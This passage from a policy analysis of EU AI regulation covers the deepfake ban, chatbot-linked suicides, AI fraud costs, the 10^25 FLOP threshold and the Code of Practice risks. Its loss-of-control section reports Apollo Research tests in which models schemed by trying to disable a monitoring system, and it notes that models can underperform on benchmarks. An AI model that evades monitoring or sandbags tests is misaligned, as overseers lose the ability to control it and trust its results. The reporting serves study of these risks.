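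Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes* shows that Virkkunen still thought existing laws, starting with the DSA, did much to ensure compliance. In the bulletin's next issue, *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI* reported that the member states' draft position now included a ban, which France and Spain had sought and Germany and Slovakia supported. Parliament's negotiators had also hesitated, leaving a ban out of their first draft, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*.

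| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 May 2025 | The Commission's incident data end |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Omnibus without a ban |
| 31 December 2025 – 8 January 2026 | Grok posts 4.4 million images |
| 15 January 2026 | 57 members of Parliament call for a ban |
| 26 January | The Commission opens its investigation into X |
| 10 March | Member states add a ban to their draft position |
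| 11 March | The Commission confirms that the Act doesn't cover the practice |
| 26 March | Parliament adopts a position that includes a ban |
| 7 May | Negotiators agree on the final terms |
| 20 May | The Commission adopts its review, which notes the gap |
| 16 and 29 June | Parliament and then the Council adopt the regulation |
| 8 July | Signature |
| 24 July | Publication |
| 2 December | The ban starts to apply |

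The European Parliament's briefing gives the adoption date as 29 May, but the European Union's regulation lists the June votes and has the July date in its title.

The review can't have caused the ban, because it came out thirteen days after negotiators settled the matter. By The Next Web's own account, governments added the ban the day before the Commission's letter of 11 March, which the site credits with the political impetus. Politicians' reaction to a single scandal explains the timing much better. The politicians were also lucky that a bill amending the AI Act was already under negotiation, since a separate bill would have taken longer.

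The package containing the ban had broad support. Eunews (2026) gives the committee vote on 18 March as 101 to 9, and the full Parliament approved its position by 569 to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The final vote was closer, at 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, as the European Parliament announced in June. Because the package also included the delayed high-risk duties, these votes are a poor measure of what members thought of the ban.

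The ban did have evidence behind it, since millions of images in nine days are about as clear a demonstration of harm at scale as a regulator will get. But the Commission had already held evidence of the same harm for months without acting on it.

### What the new ban covers

Lawmakers wrote two bans, one on systems that generate intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Providers may not sell or launch such a system in either of two situations:

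- Generating the material is the system's intended purpose, as with a nudification app.
- The system's design or features make the material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, nobody needs to modify the system significantly to get it, and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The second condition departs from classification by intended purpose. It is enough that users could predictably get Grok to undress people and that its safeguards were inadequate, whatever xAI said the system was for. Safeguards can include removing certain training data, teaching a model to refuse, filtering its output and responding to reports of abuse. To be adequate, they must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A system therefore doesn't automatically become illegal if a determined user gets past its safeguards once,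 but the provider must respond to misuse once it knows of it.

The ban on intimate material covers realistic depictions of genitals, exposed buttocks, exposed female breasts and similar intimate parts, as well as sexually explicit activity. The preamble expressly excludes partly nude images that show neither. Many of the pictures in the Grok scandal that prompted the ban put women in bikinis or underwear. These would still be lawful under the AI Act unless they showed explicit activity. Nobody has published a count of how many of the 1.8 to 3 million images would meet the new definition, so the ban might have stopped only a minority of them.

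It also does little about the people who typed the requests. A deployer breaks the law by using an AI system for this purpose, but the term covers only people using AI in a professional capacity, so other laws have to deal with private users. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to make it a crime to manipulate intimate images of someone and share them without consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm. Member states have until June 2027 to put the directive into national law.

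### Whether Europe needed another rule

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, questions whether new bans are better than enforcing existing rules vigorously. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the DSA assessed Grok, although she argues that it was part of X's service or closely related to it. One report called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". If X had assessed Grok honestly and the Commission had checked, X might have fixed the problem before users found it. The Commission's investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, eleven months after the images appeared.

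The evidence supports her complaint about enforcement, but the DSA could not have dealt with the whole problem. Its duties to assess large-scale risks apply only to the largest platforms and search engines, which excludes a small website that sells fake nudes privately to its customers. Grok's own app could also produce images that never appeared on X. The AI Act's ban applies to the system wherever it runs. The two laws can also work together, because the Omnibus put the Commission in charge of AI systems built into very large platforms.

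The first days of the EU ban illustrate how little a rule changes until someone enforces it. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were keeping nudification apps off their platforms, according to *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026). A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026). One day is too short to judge a ban, but the figure is a useful baseline for later comparison. The Commission is still consulting on guidelines that are meant to explain which safeguards are enough.

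### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

A companion chatbot plays a friend, a partner or some other character, and a therapy chatbot offers emotional support. Many people use general assistants such as ChatGPT for both purposes. The worst reported outcomes are suicides, most of which became public through lawsuits in the United States.

| Case | Allegation | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Belgian man in his thirties, died 2023 | His widow said that a chatbot on the app Chai had encouraged him | Reported by the newspaper La Libre; not a court finding |
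| Sewell Setzer III, 14, Florida, died February 2024 | His mother said that a Character.AI chatbot had drawn him into an abusive relationship | A judge let most claims proceed in May 2025; the companies agreed to settle in January 2026 |
| Adam Raine, 16, California, died April 2025 | His parents say that ChatGPT encouraged him and discouraged him from telling his family | The parents sued in August 2025; OpenAI denied responsibility that November |
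| Four further suicides, United States | Relatives say that ChatGPT contributed | Lawsuits filed in November 2025 |

The settlement in the Setzer case also covered several other families who had sued Character.AI and Google, so no court will decide in those cases whether a chatbot caused a death. In the Raine case, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had pointed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. Both sides rely on the same chat logs, which are unusually detailed evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, but nobody can tell from them what he would have done without it.

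The Raine case also shows the problem with regulating chatbots by their intended purpose. Raine's parents say he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. A rule for products sold as therapists or companions wouldn't have covered ChatGPT.

### How many users are in crisis

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

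This measures need rather than harm. People who are already suicidal talk to whatever is available, and a chatbot that directs some of them to a doctor may save lives. OpenAI also used its own software to detect these conversations and warned that they were rare and hard to measure.

A rough calculation shows why individual deaths can't establish whether chatbots raise or lower the suicide rate. The World Health Organization estimated 727,000 suicides worldwide in 2021, or about 9 per 100,000 people. If ChatGPT's 800 million users died by suicide at that rate, there would be around 70,000 deaths among them every year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised or lowered the rate by 1%, there would be about 700 more or fewer deaths a year, a change too small to see in a database that records a handful of lawsuits.

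The logs can still show that a chatbot behaved dangerously, and a regulator may reasonably act on that. A product that encourages a child's suicidal thoughts is defective even if no one can prove it changed the outcome. But claims about chatbots' overall effect on mental health need a comparison group.

### What the trials found

Trials so far have lasted a few weeks and measured milder outcomes than suicide. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a treatment chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. They randomly assigned adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders either to use Therabot for four weeks (106 people) or to join a waiting list (104 people). Among those given Therabot, depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% in people with depression, and anxiety symptoms fell by 31% in people with anxiety, considerably more than in the waiting-list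 group.

That's a large benefit, but comparing the chatbot with a waiting list makes it look somewhat better than it is. People on a waiting list know they aren't being treated, and nobody is paying attention to them. Staff also monitored Therabot's messages and could step in. The result is good evidence that a carefully built and supervised chatbot can help, but weak evidence about a commercial companion designed to keep people talking.

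Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. After 21 days, the two groups' social health and relationships didn't differ significantly. But ten minutes a day is modest use, and a study of this size could easily miss harm to a small vulnerable group.

Heavy use looks more worrying. Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning whether they used text or voice and what they talked about. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with others. However, the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

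The findings range from a clear benefit to a possible harm, but they don't contradict each other, because the products, users and amounts of use all differed. None of these trials could have detected an effect on suicide. Even among 100,000 people, the worldwide rate implies only about nine suicides a year, and it would be unethical to give suicidal teenagers an unsafe chatbot to test this.

### Why the Commission chose to monitor

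One member state and several respondents to the consultation asked the European Commission to deal with chatbots for companionship or mental health. It gave several reasons for not adding them to Annex III:

- A chatbot marketed as a treatment for a specific condition would probably be a medical device, which already faces strict rules.
- The most harmful chatbots may fall under the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities.
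- A chatbot that recognises emotions may be high-risk already.
- Chatbots have to tell users that they are machines, which may reduce some of the psychological risk.
- The DSA and data protection law provide further safeguards where they apply.

Some of these protections are weaker than they look. The Commission acknowledged that a company can avoid the medical rules by presenting its product as a wellbeing tool. The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so a chatbot that infers despair from typed messages isn't covered. Disclosure has also offered little protection in the known cases. Character.AI displayed a notice that its characters weren't real when Setzer was using it, and knowing that a companion is artificial doesn't stop people from becoming attached to it.

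The bans are hard to apply to chatbots because they require proof that the chatbot used manipulative techniques or exploited a vulnerability, that this distorted the user's behaviour, and that significant harm followed or was likely to follow. A chatbot that agrees with everything a depressed person writes may be dangerous without meeting all three conditions.

The Commission also observed that most self-help chatbots don't fit any use now on the high-risk list. That explains their current status but doesn't justify keeping them off the list. The more serious obstacle is that any addition must fall within one of the annex's eight areas, none of which covers mental health or companionship. Even with better evidence, adding companion chatbots might therefore require new legislation. Legislators had such a bill before them in early 2026 and used it to address deepfakes, but not chatbots.

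### Laws written for chatbots

Several American states have passed laws aimed at these products. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Operators must have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and they must remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they aren't talking to a person.

California's law, SB 243, followed on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot partly by its capabilities, including meeting a user's social needs and keeping up a relationship over many conversations. That definition could cover some general assistants, though the law excludes products such as customer-service bots. Operators must have a procedure for suicidal users and extra protections for users they know are minors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often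 they referred users to crisis services, which should produce data that no incident database has.

Illinois took a stricter approach in August 2025 by prohibiting companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional. The ban is clear and easy to enforce against products marketed as therapists. But it may also block tools like Therabot, which had the best trial results, while people keep confiding in general assistants that aren't marketed that way.

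The New York and California laws require a safeguard against a specific danger, whereas a high-risk listing under the AI Act would require documentation, logging and risk management for the whole system. The narrower approach suits the evidence better, because there is good reason to think that chatbots sometimes respond badly to suicidal users but much less reason to think that chatbot companionship is harmful in general. Helpline referrals only help users who call, and nobody has yet shown that the state laws reduce self-harm.

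### How much AI fraud costs

The best official figures on AI scams come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, where Americans report online fraud. Its report for 2025 was the first to count complaints involving AI separately, and it recorded about 22,000, with losses of about $893 million. The centre received about a million complaints in all, with losses of almost $21 billion, so AI featured in roughly 2% of complaints and 4% of losses.

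The average loss in complaints involving AI was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. AI may make scams more lucrative, or criminals may use it mainly for investment fraud and other schemes where losses were already high. Victims who lose more may also investigate more and be more likely to discover that a voice or video was fake.

These figures depend on what victims know and report, because nobody checks every recording to see whether software produced it. Victims may not notice a good voice clone, and they can't tell whether a criminal used a chatbot to write or translate a message. Some scams may also be wrongly attributed to AI, because victims suspect it when a human impersonator fooled them, or mention it because the criminals promised profits from an "AI trading" scheme. Under-reporting is probably the bigger problem, but the figures don't show by how much.

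The EU has no comparable number. The European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority put payment fraud in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, but they did not separate out cases that involved AI.

The consultancy Deloitte forecast in 2024 that generative AI could push American fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027, from $12.3 billion in 2023. The 2023 figure is close to all the internet-crime losses reported to the FBI that year, so it can't cover only AI fraud. The $40 billion is a forecast of total fraud losses, while the FBI's $893 million covers only losses reported in complaints that mention AI, so the two aren't comparable.

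Even a perfect count of AI-assisted scams would overstate the harm AI caused, because some of today's victims would have lost their money to an ordinary phone call. Fraudsters impersonated relatives in distress long before voice cloning. The relevant measure for regulators is marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what criminals could already do. Other scams clearly depended heavily on AI. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, transferred about $25 million after a video meeting in which the other participants, including the apparent finance chief, were deepfakes.

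### The "significant harm" condition

The European Commission wrote that the Act's ban on manipulation and deception may cover AI systems intended to facilitate fraud, provided they cause or are likely to cause significant financial harm and there is a plausible causal link between the AI and the harm.

Suppose a criminal clones a woman's voice, phones her father and asks for €500. The technique is deceptive, impairs the father's ability to make an informed decision, and leads him to make a payment he would otherwise have refused. These conditions are fairly easy to meet. It is much less clear whether €500 is significant harm, since the Act sets no minimum amount. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices mention factors such as severity, scale, the victim's vulnerability and whether the damage is reversible, so a pensioner living on €900 a month would have a stronger case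 than a surgeon.

Many small losses may also together count as significant harm. A system that takes €500 from each of 10,000 people takes €5 million in total, although no single loss is large. Article 5(1)(a) mentions harm to groups, which supports adding up the losses, but courts have not settled the question. The Commission wants to see how member states interpret "significant harm" before deciding whether the ban is too narrow.

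The condition has a sensible purpose, since advertising also tries to influence people and a ban on manipulation without a threshold could cover every pushy sales chatbot. But it also leaves the ban's coverage least certain for the most common kind of scam, which causes many small losses.

A bigger limitation is that the ban on manipulation doesn't hold providers responsible for foreseeable results when their safeguards are inadequate, as the new rule on sexual deepfakes does. Companies sell voice cloning for dubbing films, recording audiobooks and restoring speech to people who have lost it. A criminal who misuses such a product breaks fraud law in every member state, and perhaps Article 5 as well, but the additional ban is unlikely to deter someone who already risks prison. The provider could do more to prevent misuse, for example by checking that a speaker has agreed to the cloning. Respondents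 to the consultation had suggested banning voice clones in consumer products, but the Commission decided that these didn't meet the threshold for a prohibition.

### Why the outcomes differ

Neither the amount of evidence nor the severity of the harm explains why only sexual deepfakes led to a new ban. Fraud has the clearest official loss figures, and the chatbot lawsuits concern deaths, including the suicide of a teenager.

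A better explanation is that lawmakers could define the deepfake problem by its output. An inspector can type a set of requests into an image generator, check whether it undresses people, and repeat the test after the provider adds a filter. Almost nobody defends making sexual images of someone without consent, so banning them does society very little harm. Voice cloning is different because the same cloned voice can be used for an audiobook or a fraud. Similarly, a chatbot's warm reply may comfort one user and deepen another's dependence.

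Legislators acted first on sexual deepfakes partly because they were the easiest of the three harms to see. Millions of people could see Grok's public images, and journalists could count them within weeks. Conversations with chatbots are private until a family obtains the logs, and fraud victims often stay silent out of embarrassment.

They could still extend one part of the deepfake rule, the duty to adopt reasonable safeguards against foreseeable harm, to general chatbots and voice-cloning tools, whatever their providers call them. This wouldn't require banning the products. The main difficulty would be deciding which safeguards are adequate. Testers can measure how often an image generator produces nudity, but whether a reply to a suicidal user is safe depends on the whole conversation, and clinicians may disagree about it.

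## The EU's computing-power threshold for the largest models

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply regardless of the provider's stated purpose for a model, so they cover the models behind many chatbots that are not on the high-risk list. These rules place the heaviest duties on models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk when its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP here measures the total computation used in training, not its speed.

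### How Article 51 works

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through products that other companies build on the model.

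Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls into the category if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The compute threshold belongs to the first condition. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate total compute before the main training run starts, since they already have to reserve chips in advance. The provider must also test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

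A provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception, either because the model isn't among the most advanced or because it is but poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof and should submit benchmark results or forecasts. Safeguards don't count, so a model that could help someone build a weapon stays in the category even if its developer has trained it to refuse. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case.

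*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis, interprets the category more narrowly, as covering only models that have advanced capabilities and also meet the Act's separate definition of systemic risk. The difference matters most for unprecedented events, because under the Commission's approach the provider loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

The second route allows the Commission to designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider seven criteria, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces from Annex XIII:

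- the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or a substitute such as cost, time or energy use
- the types of input and output, for example biological sequences
- benchmark results and other tests of capability, including autonomy and access to tools
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users there have access
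- the number of registered end users

A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but under the European Commission's *Article 52* it needs new reasons.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes ESM3, a model that designs proteins, for designation. Its developers used about 10^24 FLOP to train it, a tenth of the threshold. Its inputs and outputs are biological, a type that Annex XIII mentions. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. Its working test for these is that they were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. ESM3 doesn't meet that test, although the Commission allows exceptions for models that can do a wide range of tasks.

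### Counting the operations

The Commission accepts any reasonable method of estimating training compute and describes two. For many language models, a short formula is enough:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

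| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Compute | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% |
| Meta's Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |

The formula is meant for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Putting all 671 billion into the formula would give about 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold, and wrongly place the model above it.

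The other method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed the developer achieved. A developer running 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 40% of their top speed would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 18 days.

The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% in estimates of training compute. A company that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 floating-point operations may have used as many as 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. This margin hardly matters for most models, because developers' totals differ from one another by factors of ten or more.

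### Where the number came from

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until nineteen months later. Parliament and the member states each added their own rules, which they then had to reconcile. In November 2023 Germany and France, with Italy's support, resisted strict rules for the most powerful models in order to spare their own AI companies, according to *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023).

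Spain, which was chairing the member states' meetings, circulated a compromise draft on 28 November. The draft, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the figure in an American executive order from the month before. A model with 10,000 business users in the EU would also have automatically counted as a systemic risk. When negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, the compute threshold was down to 10^25 FLOP. The number of business users later became one of the Annex XIII criteria.

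The published explanations give reasons for using compute but not for choosing 10^25. In the preamble (the European Commission's *Recital 111*), lawmakers called compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and required thresholds to be strong predictors of systemic risk, but cited no data. The Commission's question-and-answer document, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, says that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models and that training one at that level cost tens of millions of euros. During the negotiations, *Position Paper AI Act Trilogue*, by RCG, a group concerned with global catastrophes, had recommended compute because regulators can easily measure and monitor it.

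Negotiators probably chose 10^25 FLOP so that at least one existing model would exceed the threshold. No model known in December 2023 had used 10^26 FLOP. In *Statement AI Act Trilogue*, written the day after the deal, the legal scholar Hacker (2023) thought that only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two others exceeded 10^25, and considered even that threshold too high. At a press conference the following Monday, the Commission indicated that it had chosen the criterion to include important generative models, according to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*. It would not say which models those were and left companies to work it out.

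The 2021 impact assessment couldn't have covered the threshold, because the chapter containing it was added later. An agreement between the EU institutions lets Parliament and the Council decide whether to assess their own amendments, and they published no assessment of the new chapter. A public consultation in spring 2025 covered how to apply the rules, not whether the threshold was set at the right level.

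The Commission published data for its own, lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which it normally treats a model as general-purpose, but there is no such calculation for the higher threshold, which triggers much heavier duties. For the lower one, it calculated the training compute of eight models with roughly a billion parameters and got results between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The sample is small, but readers can check and dispute it.

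### Compute as a stand-in for danger

Regulators need a test they can apply before a model is on sale, and training compute is one of the few quantities a developer knows by then. It is also hard to manipulate, whereas a company can manipulate a benchmark score by training its model on similar questions or having it underperform. Training at this scale costs so much that most small companies don't have to think about the threshold.

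There is good evidence that compute predicts general ability. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that language models' prediction error fell smoothly as compute grew, by about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute used efficiently. But a model that predicts text better may not be better at a particular dangerous task, and a more able model isn't necessarily more dangerous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore calls compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk", suitable for deciding which models need a closer look but not which are acceptable.

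That paper praises the EU for using compute mainly as a first filter. This is fair, because the Act doesn't ban models above the threshold. But the full set of duties applies as soon as a model crosses it. The heaviest duty is to examine the model more closely, so the developer of a safe model that crosses the threshold has to spend time and money but can still put the model on the market.

The models the threshold misses are a bigger problem, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a developer in December 2026 could match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 using about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the threshold. The halving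 time could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, so over three years the compute needed could fall by a factor of anywhere from about 6 to almost 150.

The cost of using AI has also fallen quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology" (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This shows how soon abilities once limited to expensive models become available to almost anyone, though it doesn't measure training compute directly.

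Small models can also gain skills from large ones through distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "parent" model. The European Commission doesn't require developers to count the compute used to train the parent. For example, one company might use 10^26 FLOP to train a parent model, and another might use 5 × 10^24 to train a student on the parent's answers. The student may have many of the parent's abilities, but its training compute is half the threshold. If the second company generated the answers itself and kept them private, it must also count the compute used to generate them, including any answers it discarded, but this is usually far less than the compute used to train the parent.

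The threshold also leaves out compute at the time of use, because lawmakers counted only what developers use before deployment. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and often do better on hard problems the more they write. A model with 70 billion parameters needs roughly 1.4 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens and a hundred times as many to write 100,000, but its training total is the same in both cases. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) warns that developers could use techniques like these to raise a model's capabilities while staying below the threshold. Most would have a reason to do so even without the threshold, since saving compute saves money.

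The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it has indicated that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. But it has to know about the model first, and developers do not have to notify it of models below the threshold.

### Whether the line should move with the frontier

How serious these omissions are depends on whether a model's danger is judged against other models or against a fixed level. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best current models, and the European Commission confirms that the level isn't fixed. On that view, a model that matches GPT-4 using little computing power no longer belongs in the category, because GPT-4 is now far behind the best models. The provider of a model trained today with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP should also have a good chance of rebutting the presumption, and it would make sense to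 raise the threshold.

But a model that can help a novice make a pathogen is no less dangerous because a better model exists. If some abilities are dangerous at a fixed level, cheaper training will spread them to more models, and a threshold that rises with the frontier will exclude those models. The Commission argues in its questions and answers that society may adapt as models advance. For example, software companies can fix flaws that an older model can find. That argument is plausible for cyberattacks but weaker for biological weapons, because new vaccines and better surveillance take much longer to develop.

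The threshold also leaves out many harms that people have already suffered. One of the eight models in the Commission's calculation is an image generator that took about 10^23 FLOP to train, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold. People have used freely available image generators of about this size to make sexual deepfakes. The omission is deliberate, because the Act reserves "systemic risk" for harms that depend on advanced capabilities, so the term doesn't refer to the total amount of harm.

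### How many models are over the line

The number of models above 10^25 FLOP has grown quickly, although most figures are outsiders' estimates, because many developers keep their training compute secret.

| Date | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | GPT-4 and perhaps two or three others | Hacker |
| February 2025 | About 20 | *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* |
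| April 2025 | About 30 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2028 (forecast) | 103–306, most likely around 165 | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) |

The last two rows come from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. Interpolating between them gives a rough figure of 65 to 90 models for December 2026, depending on whether growth is steady or accelerating. Fewer will be subject to the duties, since some aren't on sale in the EU and the Commission treats everything a company develops from one large training run as a single model. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the category, leaving out trade secrets, and this list should eventually replace such estimates.

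At a threshold of 10^26, the same forecast gives 45 to 148 models by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. Going back to Spain's number would roughly halve the category but only postpone its growth, because many developers would soon cross the new threshold too.

The Commission must adjust the threshold when technology makes this necessary, and can do so without a new law. It considered a change in spring 2025, after DeepSeek's success. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the law firm Pinsent Masons, for its news report *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, that many models probably exceeded the threshold, while DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. The first point is a reason to raise the threshold and the second a reason to lower it, so moving it can't solve both problems.

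The Commission asked its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, to study how to classify models. The centre also assembled a group of experts who advised on the July 2025 guidelines. In those guidelines, the Commission kept compute as "the most suitable approach at present" for identifying general-purpose models, but said it would continue to look for other criteria and might use benchmarks in future. Neither the guidelines nor the 2026 amendments changed the 10^25 threshold, which was still in the law when the Commission updated its online copy on 27 July 2026.

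### The four risks in the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers to assess systemic risks but doesn't list them in its articles. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, lists them instead. Independent experts wrote it for the Commission with input from around a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess for each model in the category.

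| Risk | What it covers | Main evidence in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Making attacks or accidents easier to cause, or more destructive | Experiments and capability tests |
| Loss of control | People becoming unable to reliably direct, change or shut down a model | Laboratory tests of deception and resistance |
| Cyber offence | Large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure | Capability tests and some recorded misuse |
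| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers | Persuasion experiments |

The drafters justified the list with the Act's definition of systemic risk, its preamble and the approaches of other governments and international bodies. They also said a risk is more likely to be systemic if its effects grow with a model's capabilities or number of users, happen fast, set off further harm or are hard to reverse, or if it allows a few people to hurt very many. None of these features is about how probable the harm is. The drafters didn't estimate probabilities for the four risks or compare those risks with the ones they left out, so the choice rests on severity and expert judgement. Much of the 2021 high-risk list was chosen the same way.

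The evidence for loss of control shows how far such judgement had to go beyond the data. In December 2024 the testing organisation Apollo Research reported that five of six leading models had schemed in at least one of its tests, such as by trying to disable a monitoring system. In many of these tests, the researchers had told the model to pursue a goal at all costs and then placed an obstacle in its way. The results show that models could behave like this, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use or whether their developers would fail to stop them.

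The evidence on manipulation included controlled experiments on people. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate political and social questions online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the debates where the two differed in persuasiveness. This is solid evidence of an effect in a short conversation, but it doesn't show that a model could change the beliefs of a whole population.

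Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four. The Code lists subjects for them to consider, including discrimination, privacy, mental health, democratic processes and child sexual abuse material. But for these, the company itself decides whether its model poses a systemic risk, and it must carry out the full assessment only if it decides that the model does.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the Code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the Code went far beyond the Act, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Companies may legally refuse, but they must then show the Commission another adequate way of meeting their duties. Signing doesn't guarantee compliance. According to the European Parliament briefing, only harmonised standards can create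 a legal presumption of compliance, and by October 2026 the Commission hadn't asked for any on general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. In November 2026 it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### The dispute over discrimination

The first draft of the Code, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks. In the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. That month, several members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission, as did Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for the member states. They argued that a voluntary code was narrowing a law that elected legislators had agreed on. The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital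 rights group, also objected to the weaker treatment of fundamental rights, and Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process because the text did too little to protect access to reliable information.

The drafters had a legal argument for the change, because a systemic risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities and discrimination isn't. Rotterdam's welfare model discriminated using a few hundred decision trees, and the oldest model in the hiring audits favoured White names more clearly than the newer models did. EU equality law and other parts of the Act also cover discrimination, but hardly any other EU rules require developers to check whether their models could help someone build a weapon.

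But the preamble the drafters relied on lists harmful bias and discrimination, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, among the risks that international approaches had identified. The definition of systemic risk also names fundamental rights. The drafters weren't entirely consistent either, since they kept manipulation on the list even though small models can write persuasive propaganda too. If thousands of companies build on a biased model, the bias could spread in the way the definition describes, with each employer's software rejecting the same applicants for the same reason.

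Leaving discrimination to the high-risk rules also puts the duty on companies that may be unable to fulfil it. From December 2027, the provider of a hiring tool will have to examine its data for bias. If the tool runs on a rented language model, the provider can test the tool's decisions and change the instructions, but usually only the model's developer can make internal changes like those that worked for Karvonen and Marks.

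## Biological and chemical weapons: a category built on experiments

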